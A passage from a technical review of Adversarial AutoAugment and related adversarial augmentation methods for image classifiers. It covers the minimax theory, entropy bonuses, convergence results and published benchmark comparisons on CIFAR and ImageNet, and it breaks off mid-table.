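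The two images pull the shared adversary in different directions, which Mummadi and colleagues call competition between data points. They also studied intermediate cases, splitting each batch into groups of images that share one perturbation. Merging two groups cannot raise the worst-case loss, because the adversary could already have chosen the same perturbation for both. Adversarial training puts each image in its own group, while Adversarial AutoAugment puts all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images in a single group.

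Averaging also lets a policy score highly by ruining a few images, because cross-entropy has no upper limit. For example, a policy that produces a loss of 8 on a tenth of the images and 0.1 on the rest has a higher average (0.89) than one that produces 0.8 on all of them, even though the first policy leaves most images easy. Mummadi and colleagues saw this winner-takes-all tendency in their own attacks and capped the loss at about 1.61, its value when the correct class has a probability of 0.2. With that cap, the first policy would score only 0.25. Adversarial AutoAugment uses the average loss as its reward, without a cap.

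### The exact solution is a single policy

If one policy is harder than all the others, an exact maximiser gives it a probability of 1, as Blaas and colleagues state in their Corollary 1. In that case the best adversary doesn't mix several policies, even though the policy network outputs probabilities.

The proof is short. Let $L_j$ be the average loss under policy $j$ and $p_j$ its probability. Losses are never negative, so the Fubini–Tonelli theorem allows averaging over images first and policies second, and the expected loss is $\sum_j p_j L_j$. Let $k$ be the hardest policy. The probabilities sum to 1, so

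$$L_k - \sum_j p_j L_j = \sum_j p_j (L_k - L_j) \ge 0$$

Every term with $j \ne k$ is positive unless $p_j = 0$, so the expected loss reaches $L_k$ only if all the probability is on policy $k$. If several policies tie for hardest, any split between them is equally good. In the example, rotating with probability $p$ gives an expected loss of $1.10 + 0.15p$, which is largest at $p = 1$.

The policy network can approach this solution but can't reach it exactly. It computes its probabilities with a softmax, which turns scores into positive numbers that sum to 1, so no finite score gives a probability of exactly 1.

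The same argument applies within a policy. Each image gets one of the five sub-policies at random, so a policy's loss is the average of its sub-policies' losses, and the hardest policy is the hardest sub-policy repeated five times. An exact maximiser would therefore choose the same policy all eight times in an epoch. The eight copies of an image would differ only through the standard random crops and flips, Cutout, and any randomness in the operations. This would remove most of the variety that makes augmentation useful, and when Blaas and colleagues trained against the exact maximiser, test accuracy fell.

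### What an entropy bonus changes

An adversary keeps some variety if it also earns a bonus for spreading its probabilities. Suppose it maximises

$$\sum_j p_j L_j - \lambda \sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

where the second part is $\lambda$ times the entropy. This function is concave in the probabilities, so it has one peak, and setting derivatives to zero finds it. With a multiplier $\nu$ to keep the probabilities summing to 1, the condition is $L_j - \lambda(\log p_j + 1) - \nu = 0$ for every policy. Solving for $p_j$ gives

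$$p_j = \frac{\exp(L_j/\lambda)}{\sum_i \exp(L_i/\lambda)}$$

Fidon, Ourselin and Vercauteren (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning using Hardness Weighted Sampling*, get the same formula for choosing training examples by their loss. Zhu, Ying and Yang (2021), in *Label Distributionally Robust Losses for Multi-class Classification*, get it for weights on class labels, and show that a very small $\lambda$ leads back to the single hardest choice and a very large one to equal weights. The example behaves in the same way:

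| $\lambda$ | Probability of rotation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.00 | 1.250 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.223 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 1.181 |
| Very large | 0.50 | 1.175 |

The bonus also makes the adversary's policy change more gradually. Suppose the target network trains on rotated images until the average loss on them drops from 1.25 to 1.05, while the loss on darkened images stays at 1.10. An exact maximiser would switch from always rotating to always darkening. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the probability of rotation falls only from 0.82 to 0.38.

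Zhang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.00001, which is practically zero. At that value, a policy with a normalised loss just 0.0002 above another's would be about 485 million times as likely. Normalisation shrinks the bonus further, because dividing the losses by their standard deviation has the same effect on the solution as multiplying $\lambda$ by that standard deviation, which was about 0.22 in the worked update above.

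Yet the real policies were far more varied. Blaas and colleagues point out that the policy network chose operations fairly evenly throughout training and picked the two strongest magnitudes less than 30% of the time, compared with 20% for an even choice. This fits the earlier estimate that the network may have stayed fairly close to its random starting point.

### How the game differs from bilevel search and GANs

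AutoAugment's search is a case of bilevel optimisation, where one optimisation problem is nested inside another. It looks for the policy $\tau$ whose trained network $w^*(\tau)$ does best on validation images:

$$\min_{\tau} \; L_{\text{val}}\big(w^*(\tau)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad w^*(\tau) = \arg\min_w L_{\text{train}}(w, \tau)$$

AutoAugment chooses a policy that helps the network perform well, measured by validation accuracy rather than validation loss, but judging a policy takes a fully trained network. In the minimax game, the policy is chosen to increase the loss that the network is trained to reduce, so the current network's loss is enough to judge it.

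A policy could turn every image plain grey. With ten equally common classes, the best a classifier could then do is give each class a probability of 10%, for a loss of $\log 10 \approx 2.3$. A bilevel search would drop this policy because validation accuracy would be around 10%. The minimax objective instead rewards the policy for the high loss, which no amount of training can bring below 2.3. The objective does not rule out such policies, so $S$ has to be chosen to exclude them. Zhang and colleagues keep all magnitudes in a moderate range, which they say is to guarantee convergence.

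Generative adversarial networks (GANs) are the best-known minimax game in machine learning. A generator makes images from random numbers, and a discriminator is trained to tell them from real photographs. The generator is rewarded for images that pass as real, which keeps its output close to the data. The policy network in Adversarial AutoAugment has no such reward for realism. GAN users also usually keep the generator and discard the discriminator, whereas the purpose of Adversarial AutoAugment is to train the classifier, and the policy network can be discarded afterwards. *LatentAugment* (Kuriyama, 2023) describes Adversarial AutoAugment as an application of GANs, but Zhang and colleagues distinguish the two because their network picks transformations rather than synthesising images.

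### Distributionally robust optimisation

The game is closer to distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which trains a model for the worst case over a set of possible data distributions. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) divides the training data into groups, such as waterbirds photographed on land, and minimises the loss of the worst group. If each policy's altered copy of the training set counts as a group, the shared objective is exactly this problem with $10^{22}$ groups. Corollary 1 is then the standard fact about linear programs, which Sagawa et al. also use, that the worst mixture of groups is always a single group.

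The entropy formula also has a counterpart. *Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization with Causal and Continuous Structure* (2026) restates a 2013 result that the worst-case distribution weights each observation by $\exp(\text{loss}/\lambda)$ when the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. A distribution's divergence from equal weights is a constant minus its entropy, so penalising this divergence is equivalent to rewarding entropy.

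Sagawa and colleagues warn that if the set of distributions is too broad, the model is trained for implausible worst cases, such as grey images here. They also warn that training for the worst case stops making a difference once a network fits all its training data. On photographs of celebrities, ordinary training and group DRO both fitted the training images almost perfectly, and both had 41.1% accuracy on the worst group of test images. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, neither could fit the training data perfectly, and worst-group accuracy was 86.7% for group DRO and 37.8% for ordinary training. Augmentation probably helps, since heavily altered images are harder to fit, but the adversary still can't raise the loss much if it is close to zero under every policy.

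### LatentAugment and its limiting cases

Kuriyama's LatentAugment makes the weights depend on the image without training a second network. For each image it draws a few policies at random, six in the main experiments, and computes the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label under each. After rescaling these probabilities to sum to 1, it calls them $h_z$ and weights the policies by

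$$\tilde{h}_z = \frac{\exp(-h_z/\sigma)}{\sum_k \exp(-h_k/\sigma)}$$

A policy under which the classifier does badly has a low $h_z$ and gets a high weight. (The full method also multiplies in a running estimate of how useful each policy is, which the limits below hold constant.)

With rotation and darkening as the two policies and $\sigma = 1$, the weight on rotation is 0.66 for image A, and the weight on darkening is 0.64 for image B. Although these weights are only mildly uneven, the weighted loss is about 1.39, compared with 1.25 for the hardest shared policy. In this example, adapting the weights to each image therefore raises the loss more than perfectly optimising a shared policy does.

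Kuriyama proves that as $\sigma$ approaches 0, all the weight for each image goes to the sampled policy with the highest loss, so the training loss becomes the per-example maximum over a small random set of policies. This is the loss of an earlier method, uncertainty-based sampling. Kuriyama also proves that as $\sigma$ goes to infinity, the weights become equal and the loss becomes an average over the sampled policies. If an adversarial network draws those policies, this is Adversarial AutoAugment's loss.

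The second result is slightly weaker than it sounds. With equal weights, LatentAugment no longer favours hard policies, so any adversarial effect has to come from the added network. Without that network, equal weights give ordinary random augmentation. Kuriyama acknowledges that the method loses its efficiency advantage in this case.

The extremes also give some evidence about how strong an adversary should be. On CIFAR-10 with Wide-ResNet-40-2 and the running estimate switched off, accuracy was 96.71% at $\sigma = 0$ and 97.19% at $\sigma = 1$. However, the experiment can't separate the effect of the adversary's strength from the effect of averaging over several altered copies of each image, which helps by itself, because at $\sigma = 0$ the network learns from only one copy instead of six.

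### What alternating updates guarantee

In practice neither party solves its problem exactly. They take turns making small improvements, which in general guarantees very little. The textbook example is the game with loss $xy$, where one party changes $x$ to lower the loss, the other changes $y$ to raise it, and the solution is $x = y = 0$. If both move at the same time with a step size of 0.1, their distance from the solution grows by about 0.5% per step. If they take turns, they circle the solution forever. The equivalent in augmentation would be a target network that learns to handle rotation, then learns to handle darkening but loses some of what it learned about rotation.

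Jia and colleagues prove a convergence theorem for LAS-AT, which also trains its adversary with REINFORCE. It makes these assumptions:

- The gradients of the objective $\mathcal{L}_0$ change at a limited rate as either network's weights change (smoothness).
- $\mathcal{L}_0$ is $\mu$-strongly concave in the adversary's weights $\theta$, meaning that it curves downwards by at least $\mu$ in every direction and so has a single peak.
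- The random noise in the gradients has a variance of at most $\sigma^2$.
- The attack finds a pixel change within $\delta$ of the worst one.

With a suitable learning rate, the average squared gradient over $T$ rounds of training then satisfies

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_0(w_t)\big\|^2 \;\le\; 4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\Delta K}{T}} + \frac{5\,\delta\, L_{w\theta}^2}{\mu}, \qquad K = \frac{L_{w\theta}L_{\theta w}}{\mu} + L_{ww}$$

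$\Delta$ is the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. The constants $L_{w\theta}$, $L_{\theta w}$ and $L_{ww}$ limit how fast the gradients can change. The first term halves when training runs four times as long, but the second doesn't shrink with longer training because it comes from the imperfect attack.

A small gradient means the target network has reached a stationary point, where small changes to its weights no longer help much. Jia and colleagues conclude that their method can find the desired robust model, but a stationary point may have a high loss, and the theorem does not cover accuracy on test images. The theorem also does not match the algorithm, because $\mathcal{L}_0$ contains two extra terms that reward the adversary for helping the target network, while the target network's updates follow only the gradient of the first term.

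The smoothness assumption fails for networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, so their gradients jump at zero. Fidon and colleagues make this point about earlier DRO theory, and it also applies to the ResNets in LAS-AT. The size of $\delta$ is also unknown, because nobody can compute the worst pixel change for a large network.

Strong concavity is the least realistic of the four. It fails even in the example with two transformations. If the policy network has a single weight $\theta$ and rotates with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, the expected loss $1.10 + 0.15p$ is an S-shaped curve in $\theta$. The curve bends upwards where $p$ is below one half, and above that it flattens out without reaching a peak.

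If the adversary set the probabilities directly, an entropy bonus would make the objective strongly concave, with $\mu$ equal to $\lambda$. At Zhang and colleagues' value of $\lambda$, however, $1/\mu$ would be 100,000, making the bound too loose to be useful. The adversary actually sets the probabilities through a softmax, so the strong concavity is lost.

### Newer theory

Recent work replaces concavity with a weaker condition, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PŁ) inequality. It requires the squared gradient to be at least proportional to the distance from the maximum value, so the gradient is zero only at a maximum. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) uses a variant of it to show that, for a softmax policy with exact gradients, the gap to the best reward shrinks at a rate of $1/t$ after $t$ steps, and exponentially fast with an entropy bonus. *Global linear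 convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (2026) uses the same approach to prove a similar result in a more general setting. Both assume fixed rewards, whereas the policy network's rewards change whenever the target network is updated.

Without a bonus, the example also violates the plain PŁ inequality. The largest constant that works at a given $p$ is $0.075\,p^2(1-p)$. It is about 0.009 when both transformations are equally likely and goes to zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1, so no single positive constant works for all $p$.

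If the inequality did hold, the standard algorithm would need to take larger steps for the adversary than for the other party, by a factor on the order of $\kappa^2$ (Ha, 2026, *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games*). Here $\kappa$ is the smoothness constant divided by the PŁ constant, which is large when the adversary's problem has nearly flat regions. If the step-size ratio is of smaller order, training in some games never gets near a stationary point. Even at the best ratio, the number of steps needed grows with $\kappa^2$ when gradients are exact and with $\kappa^4$ when they are noisy. Ha also notes that an existing modification of the algorithm reduces these to $\kappa$ and $\kappa^2$.

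This theory requires the adversary to learn faster than the target network. In Adversarial AutoAugment it learns much more slowly, with one update for about every 390 steps of the target network on CIFAR-10. LAS-AT seems to be similar. Jia and colleagues write that they update the target network once for every 40 updates of the adversary, but their timings suggest the reverse. Training took 1,378 minutes when the two networks alternated equally and 365 minutes at a ratio of 40, close to the 261 minutes of ordinary adversarial training. These times only make sense if a higher ratio means fewer adversary updates. Ha's counterexamples are games built to be difficult, so they don't prove that either method fails, but they do mean that this kind of theory can't account for either method's apparent success.

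Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, show a stronger result, that alternating updates very probably reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither party can gain by changing its own choice alone. The proof requires both parties to be two-layer networks with smooth units, which excludes ReLU, and the loss to have a simple convex–concave form in terms of the networks' outputs. The width of the networks must also be at least on the order of $n^3/d$ units for $n$ training examples with $d$ inputs each, which for CIFAR-10 is roughly 40 billion units, ignoring constants.

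The theorem that comes closest to covering real networks is for a method with no second network. Fidon and colleagues sample training examples in proportion to $\exp(\text{loss}/\lambda)$, using the last recorded loss of each, and prove that sufficiently wide ReLU networks of any depth reach a near-stationary point of the DRO objective. An augmentation method could sample policies the same way, recording a loss for each instead of using REINFORCE, but it would need its own proof. Recording a loss for every policy is impossible with $10^{22}$ policies, but LatentAugment uses only 256 pairs of operations.

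## Do the gains come from the adversary?

Probably only a minority of the gains come from the adversary. In 2019, Adversarial AutoAugment beat every earlier augmentation method it was compared with, but it also trained on eight augmented copies of each image, which helps without any adversary. In the one experiment that separates the two effects, the adversary accounts for about a third of the improvement over ordinary training. Random augmentation, also using eight copies, has since matched the method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Nobody seems to have repeated the ImageNet experiment.

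### The 2019 results

Zhang and colleagues reported these test errors, in per cent, as averages of five runs:

| Dataset | Target network | Standard augmentation | AutoAugment | Population Based Augmentation | Adversarial AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 3.87 | 2.68 | 2.58 | 1.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | Shake-Shake (26 2x96d) | 2.86 | 1.99 | 2.03 | 1.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet | 2.67 | 1.48 | 1.46 | 1.36 |
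| CIFAR-100 | Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 18.80 | 17.09 | 16.73 | 15.49 |
| CIFAR-100 | Shake-Shake (26 2x96d) | 17.05 | 14.28 | 15.31 | 14.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | PyramidNet | 13.99 | 10.67 | 10.94 | 10.42 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 23.69 | 22.37 | – | 20.60 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-200 | 21.52 | 20.00 | – | 18.68 |

The 1.36% test error was the lowest of any single model on CIFAR-10 at the time. Zhang and colleagues copied the CIFAR figures for the two rival methods from their original papers, so the comparison reflects small differences in training code as well as differences between the methods.

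On CIFAR-10, Adversarial AutoAugment leads AutoAugment by 0.78 percentage points with Wide-ResNet-28-10, but by only 0.14 and 0.12 with the other two networks. Training length may explain some of this difference. Both methods trained the Wide-ResNet for 200 epochs, so with eight copies per image Adversarial AutoAugment used eight times as many altered images. It trained the Shake-Shake network for 600 epochs, whereas AutoAugment trained it for 1,800, according to the cost estimates in *TrivialAugment* (Müller and Hutter, 2021), so there it used only 2.7 times as many. But on CIFAR-100, Adversarial AutoAugment used more than five times as many altered images as AutoAugment to train Shake-Shake and still led by only 0.18 points.

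### What it cost

Zhang and colleagues estimated that ResNet-50 on ImageNet requires 1,280 GPU-hours with Adversarial AutoAugment and 15,160 with AutoAugment, about twelve times as many. AutoAugment's search accounts for 15,000 of those hours. Its final training run takes only 160, an eighth of what Adversarial AutoAugment needs.

So the saving in compute depends on how many networks people train with the same policy. AutoAugment's search happens once, and anyone can then train with the published policy for 160 GPU-hours per network. Adversarial AutoAugment takes 1,280 GPU-hours for every network. On these figures, AutoAugment uses less compute in total, including its search, from the fourteenth network onwards. Zhang and colleagues also put the elapsed time at one day instead of eleven, which assumes enough processors to work on all eight copies at once.

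Adversarial AutoAugment has since lost most of its advantage to simpler methods. RandAugment replaced the search with a small grid of settings, and TrivialAugment, described below, needs no search. Adversarial AutoAugment takes eight times as much compute as a method like TrivialAugment.

### The ImageNet ablation

An ablation removes parts of a method to find out what each one contributes. Zhang and colleagues did this for ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

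| Augmentation | Copies per image | Learning-rate schedule | Test error | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | step | 23.69% | – |
| Standard | 8 | cosine | 22.70% | 0.99 |
| Random policies | 8 | cosine | 21.68% | 1.02 |
| Adversarial policies | 8 | cosine | 20.60% | 1.08 |

The adversary accounts for 1.08 points of the 3.09-point total improvement, or 35%. The first step introduces the eight copies but also changes the learning rate schedule from a few sudden drops to a smooth decline along a cosine curve, so the contribution of the copies alone is unknown.

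Random policies with eight copies beat AutoAugment by 0.69 points (21.68% error against 22.37%) without any policy learning. That is a large part of the 1.77-point lead that Zhang and colleagues emphasise.

Still, the 1.08-point difference is well outside the variation between runs, which was about 0.15 for the full method, so something about the adversarial policies helped. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the policies are more adaptive to the training process, but their experiment can't separate the effect of adaptation from that of stronger augmentation. The policy network drifted towards large magnitudes, while the random policies presumably used all magnitudes equally often. Cubuk and colleagues had found that random augmentation works best with its strength tuned to the network and dataset. A random policy with a higher average magnitude might have recovered some or all of the 1.08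 points, but the experiment lacks this control, which is the one I would most want to see.

The policy network gets only 120 updates in this experiment, so it may stay fairly close to its random starting point. It is not obvious how such small changes would produce as large a gain as replacing standard augmentation with random policies does.

### Replaying the policies on other networks

Zhang and colleagues also saved the sequence of policies from the ResNet-50 run and used it to train other networks. A replayed policy cannot respond to the network it is training, so the comparison gives some idea of how much live opposition matters. These are again test errors in per cent:

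| Dataset | Target network | AutoAugment | Replayed policies | Live adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 2.68 | 2.45 | 1.90 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 17.09 | 16.48 | 15.49 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50-D | – | 20.20 | 20.00 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-200 | 20.00 | 19.05 | 18.68 |

On ImageNet, replaying the policies worked nearly as well as training with the live adversary. ResNet-50-D, a slightly modified ResNet-50, lost 0.20 points, and ResNet-200 lost 0.37 points, which was 28% of its lead over AutoAugment. This suggests that a fixed schedule of policies can provide most of the benefit, at least when it is transferred between similar networks on the same dataset.

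The replay lost much more of the lead on CIFAR, between 60% and 70%. But this replay changed the dataset as well as the network, and a schedule learned on large photographs may not suit tiny images. Nobody trained these networks with random policies, so it is also unclear whether the replayed policies were any better than random ones.

### A perfect adversary against random policies

If hard policies cause the gains, a stronger adversary should increase them. Blaas and colleagues tested this with TrueAdv, which finds the hardest policy exactly instead of using a policy network. This is only feasible in a much smaller search space. Their Corollary 1 shows that an adversary can do no better than this single policy.

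Random policies were competitive with TrueAdv, so even an optimal adversary brought no clear advantage. Blaas and colleagues presented the result at "I (Still) Can't Believe It's Not Better!", a workshop for promising ideas that gave disappointing results.

The policy network in Adversarial AutoAugment is much more random than TrueAdv. Strong magnitudes became more common during training, but weak ones still made up a considerable share at the end. Blaas and colleagues therefore conjecture that Adversarial AutoAugment succeeds because of the randomness in its policy network. On this view, the slow drift towards harder policies acts as a mild curriculum, in which training starts with easy examples and moves on to harder ones.

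The first half of the conjecture fits the evidence better than the second. Blaas and colleagues tried some simple curricula without an adversary, and random policies remained competitive with those too. If a gradual increase in hardness were what mattered, the curricula should have outperformed the random policies. Perhaps they increased hardness at the wrong pace, but that is a guess.

TrueAdv's results may not fully apply to the original method. Blaas and colleagues used one or two copies of each image per batch instead of eight, and the hardest policy in their smaller search space may have been unusually harmful or unusually mild. Their result is stronger evidence against the literal minimax objective than against Adversarial AutoAugment as Zhang and colleagues ran it, which may work because its policy network solves the adversary's problem poorly.

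### Random augmentation with eight copies

TrivialAugment is a very simple augmentation method with nothing to tune. For each image, it randomly picks one operation and one of 31 strengths, then applies the operation once at that strength.

Müller and Hutter recreated the eight-copy training of Adversarial AutoAugment with TrivialAugment in place of the policy network. They compared their accuracies, in per cent, with the ones Zhang and colleagues had published. The last column gives TrivialAugment's results in ordinary training:

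| Dataset | Target network | Adversarial AutoAugment, 8 copies | TrivialAugment, 8 copies | TrivialAugment, 1 copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 98.10 ± 0.15 | 98.04 ± 0.06 | 97.46 ± 0.06 |
| CIFAR-10 | Shake-Shake | 98.15 ± 0.12 | 98.12 ± 0.12 | 98.21 ± 0.06 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 84.51 ± 0.18 | 84.62 ± 0.14 | 84.33 ± 0.17 |
| CIFAR-100 | Shake-Shake | 85.90 ± 0.15 | 86.02 ± 0.13 | 86.19 ± 0.15 |

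All four comparisons with eight copies are ties. Adversarial AutoAugment's most impressive lead on CIFAR-10 had been with the Wide-ResNet. Going from one copy to eight raised TrivialAugment's accuracy on that network by 0.58 points. AutoAugment's published accuracy was 97.32%, so random choices and extra copies account for almost the whole lead.

The Shake-Shake results are even less favorable to Adversarial AutoAugment. TrivialAugment with one copy, trained for 1,600 epochs, did at least as well as either method with eight copies. On CIFAR-10 it used a third of the computation, since 600 epochs with eight copies equal 4,800 ordinary epochs.

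TrivialAugment had the advantage of much wider ranges than Adversarial AutoAugment in these tests. It rotated images by up to 135 degrees instead of 30 and shifted them by up to 32 pixels, the full width of a CIFAR image. With one copy per image, the wider ranges made no difference for the Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 but added 0.79 points on CIFAR-100. The ties on CIFAR-100 may depend on this gain. An adversary with the same ranges might also do better, or it might choose the most destructive settings and do worse.

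Müller and Hutter did not run the eight-copy test on ImageNet. Using one copy, TrivialAugment reached 78.07% accuracy with ResNet-50, while Adversarial AutoAugment reached 79.40%, so the ImageNet lead has not disappeared in the same way.

*Deep AutoAugment* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) learns its policy without an adversary. It favours transformations that produce gradients similar to those from unaltered images, which is nearly the opposite of looking for high loss. With eight copies of each image on the two CIFAR datasets, it beat both TrivialAugment and the published results of Adversarial AutoAugment.

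This comparison was somewhat lopsided. Eight-copy training is sensitive to its settings, and Zheng and colleagues searched for the best learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs for their own method and for TrivialAugment. The best runs lasted only 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 35 on CIFAR-100, where Zhang and colleagues had used 200. They did not tune Adversarial AutoAugment because it is described as adapting to the training process. But its policy network adapts only the augmentation, not the learning rate, so the method might have gained from tuning too.

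Using one copy per image on ImageNet, Deep AutoAugment reached 81.32% accuracy with ResNet-200, matching what Zhang and colleagues reported for Adversarial AutoAugment with eight copies. With ResNet-50, it reached 78.30%, 1.1 points below Adversarial AutoAugment.

### The missing reproduction

All these comparisons use the accuracies that Zhang and colleagues published. Müller and Hutter listed what was publicly available for each augmentation method and found no learned policies, training code or search code for Adversarial AutoAugment. No independent reproduction of its main results seems to have appeared since.

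Differences between code bases can easily be as large as the few tenths of a point that papers attribute to their methods. Müller and Hutter tried several changes to their set-up and could not reach RandAugment's published accuracies. For Wide-ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, they got 97.12% instead of 97.3%. When they searched all 90 combinations of RandAugment's two settings for a smaller network, the best one reached 96.42%, against 96.62% for TrivialAugment in a single training run.

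### Is harder better?

Müller and Hutter also tested hardness more directly. Using the narrower ranges, they trained Wide-ResNet-28-10 with TrivialAugment at maximum strength for every image and compared it with the usual random mixture of strengths. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was practically identical (97.45% and 97.46%). Maximum strength lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 83.54% to 82.98% but raised it on SVHN from 98.05% to 98.16%. They suggest that SVHN differs because house numbers stay readable under drastic colour changes. The effect of hardness evidently depends on the dataset, so hardness alone is a poor predictor of whether an augmentation will help.

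*MaxUp* (2021) gives the most encouraging evidence that training on hard examples helps. It creates several randomly augmented copies of each image and trains only on the one with the highest loss, and it consistently beat its baselines on image classification and on 3D point clouds. Its adversary is much gentler than TrueAdv because it chooses separately for each image, and only among a few random candidates, so the training data stay varied. In Kuriyama's experiments with LatentAugment, however, weighting all six random copies worked better than training on the hardest alone. A mild preference for hard examples may therefore help, provided the augmentation stays mostly random.

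### Adapting without an adversary

An augmentation policy can respond to the target network without trying to defeat it. Christensen, Bench and colleagues (2026), in *Ctrl-A*, adjust the strength of augmentation much as a thermostat adjusts heating. Every five epochs, the program applies each operation at increasing strengths to 1,000 held-out images and measures how far accuracy falls. It then caps the operation at the strength where accuracy drops to a fraction $\xi$ of its normal value. The same feedback loop updates $\xi$:

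$$\xi_{j+1} = \xi_j + k\,(1-\xi_j)(\kappa_j - \kappa^*)$$

Here $j$ counts the five-epoch phases, $k$ sets the speed of adjustment, and $\kappa_j$ is the training loss on altered images divided by the loss on held-out images. The target $\kappa^*$ is 2 in the main experiments. Suppose $\xi$ is 0.9, $k$ is 1 and the ratio is 1.5. Augmentation is then too weak, so $\xi$ falls by 0.1 × 0.5 to 0.85, which allows stronger operations. If the ratio rises above 2, the program weakens them again. Adversarial AutoAugment has no such correction, because its reward always increases with the loss.

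This feedback did not improve accuracy with the usual training recipe for Wide-ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10. Ctrl-A reached 97.53%, and TrivialAugment reached 97.60% with the same operations. Christensen and colleagues traced this to Cutout, which the recipe applies to every image and which already provides much of the needed difficulty. When they removed Cutout, trained for 500 epochs instead of 200 and changed a few other settings, Ctrl-A reached 98.20% and TrivialAugment 97.89%.

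Even this lead of 0.31 points is not all due to feedback, because Ctrl-A applied two operations to each image and TrivialAugment only one. With one operation, Ctrl-A reached 98.01%, within the margin of error of TrivialAugment's score. The choice of operations and ranges mattered about as much, since TrivialAugment scored only 97.51% with the standard operations and ranges. The finding about Cutout also matters for the older comparisons, because nearly all of them used the same recipe and so may have hidden real differences between methods.

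### Guided and random search compared

*A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (Dang, Sura and Xiong, 2026) makes a closer comparison between adversarial and random search, though on an unusual task. Some people protect their images from unauthorised training by adding faint patterns, which in this paper change each pixel value by at most 8/255. A network trained on these images learns the patterns instead of the objects and then fails on ordinary images. Augmentation can destroy the patterns, and a transformation that sharply raises the loss of a network relying on them has probably done so. High loss is therefore a more sensible goal here than in ordinary training.

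Dang and colleagues first trained a ResNet-18 on protected images and froze it. They then used gradients to find transformations that raised its loss, with a penalty for changing the image too much. The baseline drew transformations at random from the same set. They trained a new network in the same way with each method, and for the first 50 epochs kept only the hardest of several altered copies of each image. Because this made the random method partly adversarial too, the comparison isolates the effect of the guided search rather than the effect of using hard examples.

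The table gives percentage accuracy on ordinary test images for ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The guided search was run on only the first kind of protection. UEraser is an earlier method with a fixed, hand-picked set of augmentations.

| Protection of the training images | Guided search | Random search | UEraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | 80.0 | 77.29 | 83.88 |
| Targeted adversarial poisoning | 80.0 | 77.29 | 88.39 |
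| Self-ensemble protection | 78.06 | 70.76 | 89.74 |
| Neural tangent generalisation attack | 54.95 | 80.28 | 90.21 |
| Autoregressive perturbations | 22.10 | 48.01 | 89.36 |
| Deep-Confuse | 70.34 | 90.44 | 89.66 |
| None | 95.57 | 94.78 | 91.93 |

The guided search did 2.7 points better on the protection it was trained against, but about 20 to 26 points worse on three of the others. Dang and colleagues attribute this to specialisation, since the policy learns to break one kind of pattern and can be useless against another. The first two rows are identical for both searches, which looks like a copying error. The 2.7-point advantage also disappeared on other networks, with 83.09% against 83.21% on ResNet-50 and 76.91% against 76.78% on MobileNet-V2.

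A second guided search, this time run against the neural tangent protection, beat random search there, where the first had lost. It reached 85.88% with ResNet-18, and its lead over random search ranged from 5.6 points on that network to 16.8 on MobileNet-V2. However, the second guided search could also convert images to greyscale, which earlier work had found effective against many protections. The random search scores are identical to before, so that search may not have had this operation.

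UEraser beat the guided search on every protection, and it beat the random search on all but Deep-Confuse. On unprotected images, the setting closest to Adversarial AutoAugment's, the guided search was 0.8 points better than the random search with ResNet-18, about equal with ResNet-50, and 3.3 points worse with MobileNet-V2.

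## What stops the adversary from making useless or mislabelled examples?

The adversary has to be restrained by something outside the minimax objective, because that objective gives it a high reward for ruined or mislabelled images. Adversarial AutoAugment relies mainly on hand-set limits on the strength of each transformation. Other methods penalise images that differ too much from the original, or require that a network still recognise them. Such restraints clearly help when the adversary could otherwise destroy images, but on standard benchmarks they bring little or no gain over good ordinary augmentation.

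### How an adversary wins by ruining images

Suppose a digit classifier receives an upside-down 6 that is still labelled 6. A good classifier classifies it as a 9 and might give the label 6 a probability of 0.005, for a loss of about 5.3. The loss is high because the classifier is right about how the image looks, and the adversary gets a large reward for it. Training then pushes the classifier to label such images 6, although they look like real 9s. If the training data contain as many upside-down 6s as upright 9s, the classifier can do no better than give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of 0.69 on both kinds of image.

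In *Self-supervised Label Augmentation via Input Transformations* (2019), Lee, Hwang and Shin trained a linear classifier on raw pixel values to tell 6s from 9s. Its error was 0.2% on upright digits, but rose to 13% when they rotated the digits by multiples of 90 degrees and kept the labels.

Augmentation can also reduce accuracy when the label stays correct. Lee and colleagues added the same rotations to CIFAR-10, where an upside-down car is still a car, and accuracy fell from 92.39% to 90.44%. They suggest that forcing a network to treat all four rotations alike makes the task harder. *Learning to Compose Domain-Specific Transformations for Data Augmentation* (2017) assumes that when transformations fail, they usually push an image out of the relevant distribution altogether rather than turn it into another class.

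Suzuki (2022), in *TeachAugment*, tested what happens when a capable adversary simply maximises the loss. Two small networks replaced the usual list of operations, one changing colours and the other moving, stretching and turning the image. Suzuki then trained Wide-ResNet-28-10 with several objectives for the adversary, keeping everything else the same. These are the error rates in per cent:

| Adversary's objective | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
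|---|---|---|
| None (flips, crops and Cutout) | 3.1 | 18.4 |
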